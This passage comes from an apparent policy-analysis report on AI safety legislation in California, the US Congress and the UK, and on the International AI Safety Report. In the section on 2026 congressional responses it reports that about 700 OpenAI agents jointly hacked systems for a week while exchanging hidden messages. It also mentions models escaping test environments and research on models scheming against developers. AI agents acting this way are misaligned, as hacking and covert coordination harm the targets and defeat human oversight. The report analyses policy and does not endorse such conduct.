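The group published a draft in March and the final report on 17 June. The report offered eight principles but did not endorse or oppose any bill. It advised policymakers to seek greater transparency, collect reports of incidents after a model's release, and choose carefully which developers a rule covers, among other things. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 to require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. His office presented these requirements as a way to make companies'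 voluntary commitments compulsory. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing risk, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law corresponds to the report as follows.

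| Subject | The experts' advice | SB 53 as signed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers should disclose more about safety practices and testing | Published frameworks and pre-release reports | Close |
| Incidents | Create a system for reporting harmful events | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Close |
| Coverage | Set thresholds to suit the purpose of a rule and update them | Computing power and revenue; a state department recommends updates | Close |
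| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, contractors and third parties | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks | Partial |
| Outside evaluation | A key way to increase transparency | No compulsory audits | Missing |

The wording of the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is better evidence of influence than the similar subject matter. The legislature found that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", which the experts' principle lists in the same order. The experts also named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments for increasing transparency. The corresponding finding in SB 53 uses almost the same sentence but omits third-party evaluations, which the law does not require. Whoever drafted the finding evidently copied the principle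 and removed that instrument for this reason.

Before the final vote, legislators removed the bill's requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. They also dropped a power for the attorney general to revise the law's definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature noted that companies would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, and would instead send summaries to the state in confidence. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that, in the last weeks of bargaining with industry, Wiener had made or accepted amendments that narrowed who could claim whistleblower protection and what they could report.

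The expert panel probably had more influence on Newsom than on Wiener. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The parts that survived do so, but Wiener hardly needed a panel to suggest incident reports or whistleblower protection, since both were in SB 1047. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing that bill was a lack of evidence. He had since chosen experts to supply the evidence and received their report, so a second veto on the same grounds would have been awkward. He may also have signed because the new bill required much less of companies. It contained neither a shutdown requirement nor a fixed testing regime, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) notes, and Anthropic had endorsed it.

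New York passed a similar law without commissioning a report. Its legislature approved the bill in June 2025, days before the California experts published their final report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) described the two measures as mirroring each other. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

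### A report that recommends nothing

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned a shared account of the science from independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel could comment, but the writers had "full discretion" over the content.

They use that discretion to describe risks and possible safeguards without recommending any policy. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document, and harder for an opponent to dismiss the evidence as a pretext for a particular law. But it also means the report gives ministers no policy to propose, even if it persuades them.

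The UN's climate panel follows a similar rule and was partly the model for how Bengio's team arranged the AI report. Climate assessments run to thousands of pages, so they come with a technical summary and a much shorter summary for policymakers. In the AI report, a minister can stop after the executive summary, an adviser can go on to an extended summary for policymakers, and a specialist can use the full text and its references. An official who doubts a line in the summary can look up the evidence behind it.

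Government delegates approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and sometimes softens the text, but it makes the findings awkward for a government to dispute afterwards. No government has to approve Bengio's summary, so his team can publish faster and more freely, but governments are less committed to its contents. The United States supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

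Even without having to wait for government approval, a yearly report was too slow. While the January 2025 edition was in production, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done far better than earlier models on difficult tests of reasoning and programming, and Bengio had to add a note about this at the front. His team therefore began to publish shorter "key updates" between editions, each limited to a few subjects. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), published the next month, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The Australian government put the second update on its website and named the Australian organisations that had contributed.

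The most prominent official to use the report was probably Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, two weeks after the first edition came out, he cited it on the possibility that danger could come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. In the same speech he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. Kyle's speech counts as a public statement on the scale of policy uptake, but he was citing his own government's project, since Britain had commissioned the report on behalf of the other governments and provided its secretariat. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, but Kyle left the post in September 2025 without having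 introduced a bill to do so.

Bengio's team timed both editions of the report for international summits, but it had little visible effect on the outcomes. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a closing statement that praised the earlier safety summits and set no new safety requirements. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on governance and did too little on national security. A year later, the International AI Safety Report (2026) said its findings would inform discussions at the summit in New Delhi, but the declaration there focused on spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives.

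The report may have had more effect on other documents. The California experts cited it and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio also led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. He would have brought the same knowledge to that work even if he hadn't written the report, so the code is not clear evidence of the report's influence.

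### What the four cases can separate

Length explains little about which reports become law, since Congress adopted recommendations from the commission with the longest report and California legislated after the shortest. Being officially commissioned is not enough either, since Gladstone and Bengio's team both wrote officially commissioned reports that did not become law.

It's harder to tell whether ready legal text matters. The NSCAI and the California experts both got results, though only the NSCAI supplied draft bills. But Wiener already had the text of SB 1047 and a live bill to amend, so California's legislature wasn't starting from principles alone. This suggests that the text can come from outside the report.

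The two successful reports shared two other advantages. Their clients could make law, Congress by passing a bill and Newsom by signing one, and in each case a suitable bill was already moving. The State Department had neither advantage. The governments at Bletchley could legislate at home but had no common bill to put the evidence into. Because power and timing go together in all four cases, comparing the reports cannot show which mattered more. It would help to study a report for a powerful client with no bill in progress, or one for a weak client that arrived just as legislators were looking for amendments.

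Comparing recommendations within a single report is more informative, because the client, the writers and the length are the same. The NSCAI recommended both a new reporting line at the Pentagon and $32 billion a year for research, and Congress readily approved the reporting line. The California experts favoured both published safety information and third-party evaluation, but the legislature required only the information. In both cases, legislators chose the measures that cost taxpayers or companies less. A good client, ready text and a convenient bill may therefore help most with measures that few people strongly oppose, unlike a licensing agency or a limit on training.

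A rejected recommendation can return in a later bill. A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives has since drafted a federal bill for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the bill would also require these developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their compliance, which is close to the requirement that California's legislators removed.

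## What did the 2026 warnings from AI company staff change in Washington?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. By early December Congress had passed no law in response. The most promising bill, which senators had started on before Coxon's post, stalled despite the calls for action, while the White House and the companies agreed on voluntary commitments.

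### Asking for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't list the tools, but they would presumably include a way to check that a rival has slowed down. Zvi, who endorsed the letter, stressed that it asked governments to prepare for a slowdown and took no position on whether to start one.

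The organisers wrote "pace" rather than "pause", which would have reminded readers of the six-month halt that governments declined to impose in 2023. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The wording let people sign who thought a slowdown was premature or might never be necessary. One was Dean Ball, who had objected to the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* and had since joined OpenAI. He said he did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

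The careful wording also made the letter less clear. In a commentary that Zvi reprinted, Nate Soares of MIRI accused it of "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments and hack companies, while many signatories meant machines that permanently escape human control. A senator who read the phrase the first way could reasonably fund cybersecurity and consider the problem solved.

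A small share of the companies' employees signed the letter. On the day of publication, Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so most of their employees risked little by signing.

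The federal government did not take up the request. The White House was already working on a voluntary scheme under an executive order of 2 June, and it reportedly finished the scheme in August. According to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), developers of certain models would give the government up to 30 days' access before release. But the scheme covers only hacking abilities, not the pace of development or other countries, and the administration has kept the text secret. In September the administration rejected global governance at the UN, which came close to refusing the request.

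State legislators were more receptive. On 4 September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote, in a joint statement published by the New York State Assembly, that coordinated initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The phrase is distinctive enough to suggest they took it from the letter. However, they asked the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, whereas the employees had gone to the government because they thought competition made such an agreement too hard.

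### The rival letter on open weights

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It had 235 corporate signatories by early August, according to Willison. The companies argued that closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

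The two letters are in tension. A government can tell a company to stop running a model on its own servers, but once the company has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can keep using and modifying them. OpenAI supported both letters, which is consistent only if companies keep the most advanced models closed. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out that this request came days after the same laboratories had championed openness.

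The open-weights companies got more of what they wanted. The White House scheme exempts open models, including those from China, however capable they are, as Lau and colleagues reported. The companies' letter may not have been the reason, because the administration may have settled the exemption before the letter appeared. It had shared a draft with the laboratories by 27 July, three days after the companies published their letter, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The letter also asked the government not to restrict something, which is easier to grant than a request for a new international programme.

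### Coxon's post

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their own technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and warned that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the number of readers was probably lower.

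Within a day, several Anthropic employees supported Coxon's account of what his colleagues believed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that Samuel Marks wrote that it could happen in the next few years. These statements left little doubt that at least some people at the company held the belief, but they did not show that it was correct or how many others shared it.

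The resignation may have carried weight because researchers who don't sincerely fear extinction are unlikely to give up their jobs to warn about it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 2 in 100 researchers who sincerely fear extinction would resign and say so in public, but only 1 in 1,000 of the others would. A resignation then multiplies the odds that the researcher is sincere by 20. If half of the fearful researchers and a fifth of the others would sign a letter that their employer had endorsed, a signature multiplies those odds by only 2.5. A gap like this would explain how one resignation could impress a legislator who was unmoved by a thousand signatures.

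How much Coxon gave up is harder to establish. Solender reported that he left Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. MPR News reported that, by his own account, he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both can be true if he spent most of that time at OpenAI. Technology companies commonly make new employees wait a year before they own any shares. If Anthropic did the same, Coxon gave up only shares he would have earned by staying. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so those shares could still have been worth a lot of money. He also gained a very large audience, which some people would value as much as a salary.

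The four months also matter because someone so new to a company may not know what most of his colleagues think. Hubinger and Marks made this less of a problem by confirming his account while they still worked there.

His date became less precise as the warning spread. He had written of the end of the decade, then a little over three years away, but Solender's article summarised the warning as one about "the next decade", which could mean ten years. The difference would matter to a legislator deciding whether the subject can wait until after an election.

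### What members of Congress did with it

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to make AI developers build in a "kill switch" that lets a human shut a system down. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced that bill with him, was more cautious and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

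Some members were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. The same member supported a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI. One anonymous remark can't show how common this reaction was, but it is a reminder that the members who posted about Coxon were those he had persuaded or who already agreed with him. Researchers have tested this reaction directly in experiments on readers.

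The Republican leaders who controlled the agenda were also unpersuaded. The House had about a week of work left before a recess that would last until after the November elections. On 14 September a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had said the day before that Congress should not "smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

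Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They had introduced it in September 2025, so neither the July letter nor Coxon inspired it. In a new letter to congressional leaders, the senators gave a different reason for urgency, writing that swarms of AI agents hacking into websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

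On 16 September, the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Senate leaders its letter asking for binding standards. Senator John Kennedy planned to seek passage of his own kill-switch bill the same day. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought broader legislation would be impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

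### Did Coxon start the Senate talks?

The bill with the best chance of passing was one that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites people who told Semafor, a news outlet, that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill.

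The dates don't support that account. On 30 July, nearly six weeks before the post, Klobuchar told a hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). That report doesn't mention Cruz, so he may have joined later. *Pacing the Frontier* probably didn't prompt the bill either, because it was published only two days before the hearing and senators rarely agree on a joint bill that quickly.

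Coxon may not have sped up the bill. On 10 September the senators were considering introducing it as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Congress usually returns from its summer recess around Labor Day, which fell on 7 September, so this was roughly the schedule Klobuchar had announced in July. His post brought the negotiations much more attention, and the sources who credited him may have meant that.

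The summer's security incidents better explain the first wave of bills. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models that same day, and Lieu and Moran introduced theirs two days later, according to Lau and colleagues. Warner's staff can't have written a bill in a few hours, so they had probably started before OpenAI's announcement, but both bills predate the employees' letter.

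The response in August is a rough comparison for the response to Coxon's post, because the incidents were public and Coxon had not yet written anything. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 OpenAI agents had worked together on the attack for seven days and exchanged hidden messages. Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of three AI companies asking them to pause, citing models that had escaped their test environments and the use of AI to design viruses. Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Johnson for hearings. Lau and colleagues reported that five Democratic senators wanted to know how the White House was handling frontier models. The incidents alone were therefore enough to make some legislators act, but many more spoke up within days of Coxon's post.

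Timing may help explain why 1,100 people got a weaker response than one man. *Pacing the Frontier* came out just before Congress's August recess, while his post appeared in September, when Congress was back in Washington and an election was eight weeks away. OpenAI was also lobbying, and on 9 September, the day after the post, it emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse.

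The incidents probably also made Coxon easier to believe. Without them, a legislator might have dismissed a warning about uncontrollable AI as science fiction. Because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, legislators could also have seen the hacks alone as an ordinary security failure. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) listed both the hacks and the researchers' warnings as sources of pressure on Congress. If each made the other more persuasive, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

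### Why the talks stalled

The senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which AI developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Rozen reported that negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

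This went much further than the employees had asked for in July. It also conflicted with the coalition's position, stated in its letter, that states should remain free to adopt stricter rules. An advocate who wanted federal action on catastrophic risk could therefore oppose the only federal bill likely to get a vote.

Disagreements over how far to go were public within three days of Coxon's post, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted national laboratory scientists to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological and nuclear weapons. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

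Coxon's post did not address whether a court or the Commerce Department should have the final say on a release, or whether Congress should override California. A senator who had just become convinced that AI could kill everyone still had to decide both questions.

### 29 September

That day Warner asked the Senate to pass a new bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

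Cruz objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said he shared the concerns about AI safety, but that the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He wanted independent judges to have a role, and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His objection prevented a vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported the bill.

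At the White House, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, lists specific steps, and suggests it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". When reporters asked Trump why companies should regulate themselves, he said their leaders were "outstanding people". Senator Brian Schatz, who supported Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for some of the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of their investors.

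The accord may have made legislation less likely. Speaker Johnson praised the industry's principles and promised only that Congress would continue to deliberate. Legislators under pressure to act could now point to the accord instead of passing a law.

| Date | Government response | Likely prompt | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–23 July | Warner, then Lieu and Moran, introduce bills | Earlier work and the Hugging Face breach | Formal proposal |
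| 30 July | Klobuchar announces a bill with Thune | Unclear; too soon after the July letter | Public statement |
| 4 September | State legislators call for a pacing framework | July letter and incidents | Public statement |
| 9–11 September | Dozens of members call for action | Coxon's post | Public statement |
| 11 September | Senators negotiate a duty of care | Talks that predate the post | Formal proposal, never introduced by early December |
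| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal seek a vote on their 2025 bill | Agent hacking | Formal proposal |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar announce a ban on superintelligence | Incidents, then the staff warnings | Formal proposal |
| 29 September | Cruz blocks Warner's second bill | Incidents and general alarm | Formal proposal |
| 29 September | Trump and company heads sign the accord | Several causes | Public statement; not binding |

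Only two entries in the table are strongly linked to a staff warning, and both are public statements. The sponsors of the formal proposals had either started before the warnings or had other reasons to act.

### Amodei's essays and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei's longer essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. The essay was part of a wave of industry appeals that met with little urgency in Washington, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

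In the second part, published in November, Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

The waiting period is the most direct response to the concern in the July letter about AI that speeds up its own development. Suppose a company takes *c* days to build each new model with help from the last, and must then wait *w* days before using it. Each generation takes *c* + *w* days, so progress runs at *c*/(*c* + *w*) of its previous speed. With a 90-day wait, a company that needs 180 days per model keeps two-thirds of its speed. If AI has cut the building time to 10 days, the company keeps only a tenth. The rule therefore has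 little effect at an ordinary pace but would slow a runaway acceleration sharply, to about four generations a year at most. This calculation may overstate the slowdown because it assumes that the company makes no progress during the wait, when its staff could keep working with older models.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry that benefits itself by shaping the rules meant to restrain it. Vance had suggested something similar in September with his "Trojan horse" remark. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic was also influencing legislation directly. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relayed a report, apparently in late October, that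 the three senators had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's position in that dispute. The company reportedly wanted the bill to make companies disclose the risks of their systems to the public, which would have added to its own obligations. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, and dropping that power would have limited the government's control over the company. But in November Amodei proposed that the government be able to block risky training. Either Anthropic had softened its position, or it accepted the power in principle but disliked the form it took in the Senate draft.

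One reply to Sacks is that several of the measures would restrict Anthropic as much as any other company. A compulsory wait hurts the company with the strongest model most, and Anthropic had one of the strongest. But a leading company that expects rivals to catch up might welcome a wait that applies to everyone. Trump had also made nearly the opposite accusation in September, when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. If he was right that the rules could do this, they would be a poor means of regulatory capture.

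A rule may both suit Anthropic and reduce the danger, so an official can't tell from the company's motives whether its proposal is good. Those motives do affect how much weight the official should give to the company's word. Amodei runs a company that would profit from well-chosen rules, so a sceptic can discount his essays. Coxon is harder to discount because he gave up his stake, but he had no bill to suggest.

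By early December, the November essay had drawn a public rebuttal from Sacks, but Congress had not enacted the essay's proposals. Outside testing and a power to block dangerous systems had already appeared in Senate texts in September, so a later bill that included them would be weak evidence of Amodei's influence. A bill that included the 60-to-90-day wait would be better evidence, because that proposal is unusual and easy to recognise.

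States had meanwhile gone further than Congress. Illinois enacted a frontier safety law on 6 July, before any of these warnings, according to Lau and colleagues. By September, California had followed with a law under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, LaCasse reported. The Senate negotiators were considering whether to stop states from enforcing some such laws.

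## What happens when lawmakers are briefed in person?

Between September 2024 and February 2026, an adviser at ControlAI, the campaign group behind Britain's superintelligence bill, gave 140 introductory briefings on extinction risk to British parliamentarians and their staff. By early May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's campaign statement. Some signatories proposed an emergency power to shut down AI systems, and later a ban on superintelligence. Ministers rejected the ban. When they announced other AI measures that autumn, they cited security incidents and official advice as their reasons.

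The adviser, Leticia García Martínez, has published two accounts of the work. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the meetings up to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* continues to February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of the 140 briefings and only their staff in the other 14. Of the sample, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. A colleague usually came with her.

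### Forty-five minutes with a parliamentarian

García Martínez begins by quoting the 2023 extinction statement, handing over the list of signatories and explaining who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. If she simply said that AI might wipe out humanity, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to prove it without any scientific standing. Some parliamentarians read down the list and remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." By then they usually want to know what worries the signatories, and she can explain.

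Some reply that technology executives exaggerate the dangers to attract investors. She accepts this as a fair concern, then points to the scientists on the list and to employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak out.

She cites long reports but doesn't ask anyone to read them. On loss of control, she mentions the 2025 International AI Safety Report and Peter Kyle's Munich speech, which cited it. For evidence that AI models can scheme against their developers, she often uses a Times article about research by Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour. She also brings other press cuttings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI's help, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

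She explains the mechanism aloud by saying that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that nobody programmed the behaviour that worries people. She prefers short lines because a parliamentarian who supports the campaign will have to defend it to colleagues and constituents. A dense argument might persuade someone during the briefing but be forgotten a week later.

A conversation also brings out assumptions that a document might never address. One parliamentarian told her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for!" A member of staff thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. An adviser can ask questions and respond to the answers, including objections that a report's writers would not have foreseen. But she also chooses which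 evidence the parliamentarian sees, and nobody in the room argues the other side. Parliamentarians do hear it elsewhere. Lord McNally told the House of Lords in June 2026 that briefings for his committee seemed to come "from two directions", one of them the technology sector, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

At the end comes a request. One parliamentarian had interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask what he or she could actually do about the problem, and since then García Martínez has mentioned the next steps earlier. The main one is to support this 77-word statement:

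- The first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority.
- The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services.
- The third warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- The fourth calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

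Supporters of ControlAI's statement don't have to believe that AI could cause extinction, because its first sentence only reports what other people have said. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and Labour MPs could sign it as a defence of their own manifesto, which had promised the kind of regulation the statement calls for. Still, several MPs and staff who saw the text early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and some people did sign.

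### Why offices seldom read technical papers

An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four. Peers often have fewer, and some have none. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, and most wanted to learn but said they had no time.

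At two minutes a page, an aide would need more than seven hours to read the 2026 International AI Safety Report, nearly ten times the length of a briefing. The aide may also have to cover housing, health and transport. In her second account, García Martínez writes that such offices certainly don't have time to search for "meaty papers" and work out what the technical terms mean. She still depends on those papers and, in effect, reads them for the parliamentarian. This saves time but leaves the parliamentarian relying on her selection and honesty.

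Companies have far more people to do this work, and they concentrate on ministers. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the AI industry between October 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI mostly spoke to parliamentarians, who could question ministers. These figures don't show that the companies had undue influence, since ministers are supposed to meet the businesses their policies affect.

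### When support became easier to win

In the first account, about one in three parliamentarians who attended a briefing supported the statement. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, puts the later rate at about one in two, and lgonza gives 48.5%. The number of supporters had passed 100 by February 2026. Of the 125 supporters in early May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

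García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to recruit, because nobody wanted to be first. Numbers then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 to 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. This fits the idea of common knowledge behind the 2023 extinction statement, but by then she also had months of practice, more constituents were writing to their MPs, and AI was in the news more often. She mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as outside causes.

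Timing may also explain part of the rise from one in three to one in two. A peer who heard the briefing in April 2025 and signed that September would count as a refusal in the first account and a success in the later figures.

Many supporters appear to have signed without a briefing. The 48.5% figure excludes anyone who signed by email or before a meeting began. Applied to the roughly 160 meetings lgonza reports, it gives about 78 supporters, or fewer if some meetings were follow-ups. So at least about 47 of the 125, more than a third, signed some other way. lgonza estimates that constituents' emails directly produced only five to ten supporters. Colleagues probably recruited many of the others, which fits García Martínez's description of support spreading through Parliament. Some supporters may therefore never have heard her explanation.

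Supporters do not all want the same thing. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Fortune that for her, success would include both serious investment in Britain's own AI industry and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

### From signatures to a bill

In the Lords debates of January 2026, some speakers went well beyond the campaign statement. One asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban (Westminster Brief's *AI Systems*). Baroness Harding cited a precedent that the statement doesn't mention, the Warnock committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research long before scientists could reach it (Westminster Brief's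 *Superintelligent AI*). Peers were by then making the argument in their own way, as ControlAI had hoped.

Ministers gave much the same answer each time. On 8 January, Lord Leong pointed to the AI Security Institute's tests and a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, and said experts disagreed about when superintelligence might arrive (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems*, 2026). On 3 February, the government promised to legislate "where necessary", but carefully, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026).

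On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. ControlAI had helped draft the amendment, which would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* described as potentially the first definition in law. The definition describes what such a system could do, so an inspector would still need a way to recognise one before it did any of those things.

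Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill in September. Pinsent Masons noted that it would create criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban, and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Stan reported that the MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister in support included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government turned the bill down. On 28 September, Lord Wood repeated that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Baroness Lloyd had said the same in January, so the official position on new law had not changed after eight more months of campaigning.

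Signing the statement does not commit a lawmaker to voting for a ban. About 46 of the supporters in May were MPs, roughly 7% of the House of Commons, and those in the governing party would usually have to follow its instructions on a vote. The devolved members cannot vote on bills at Westminster. Having draft legislation ready was not enough to secure a ban either. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the group had also written a separate bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to Downing Street.

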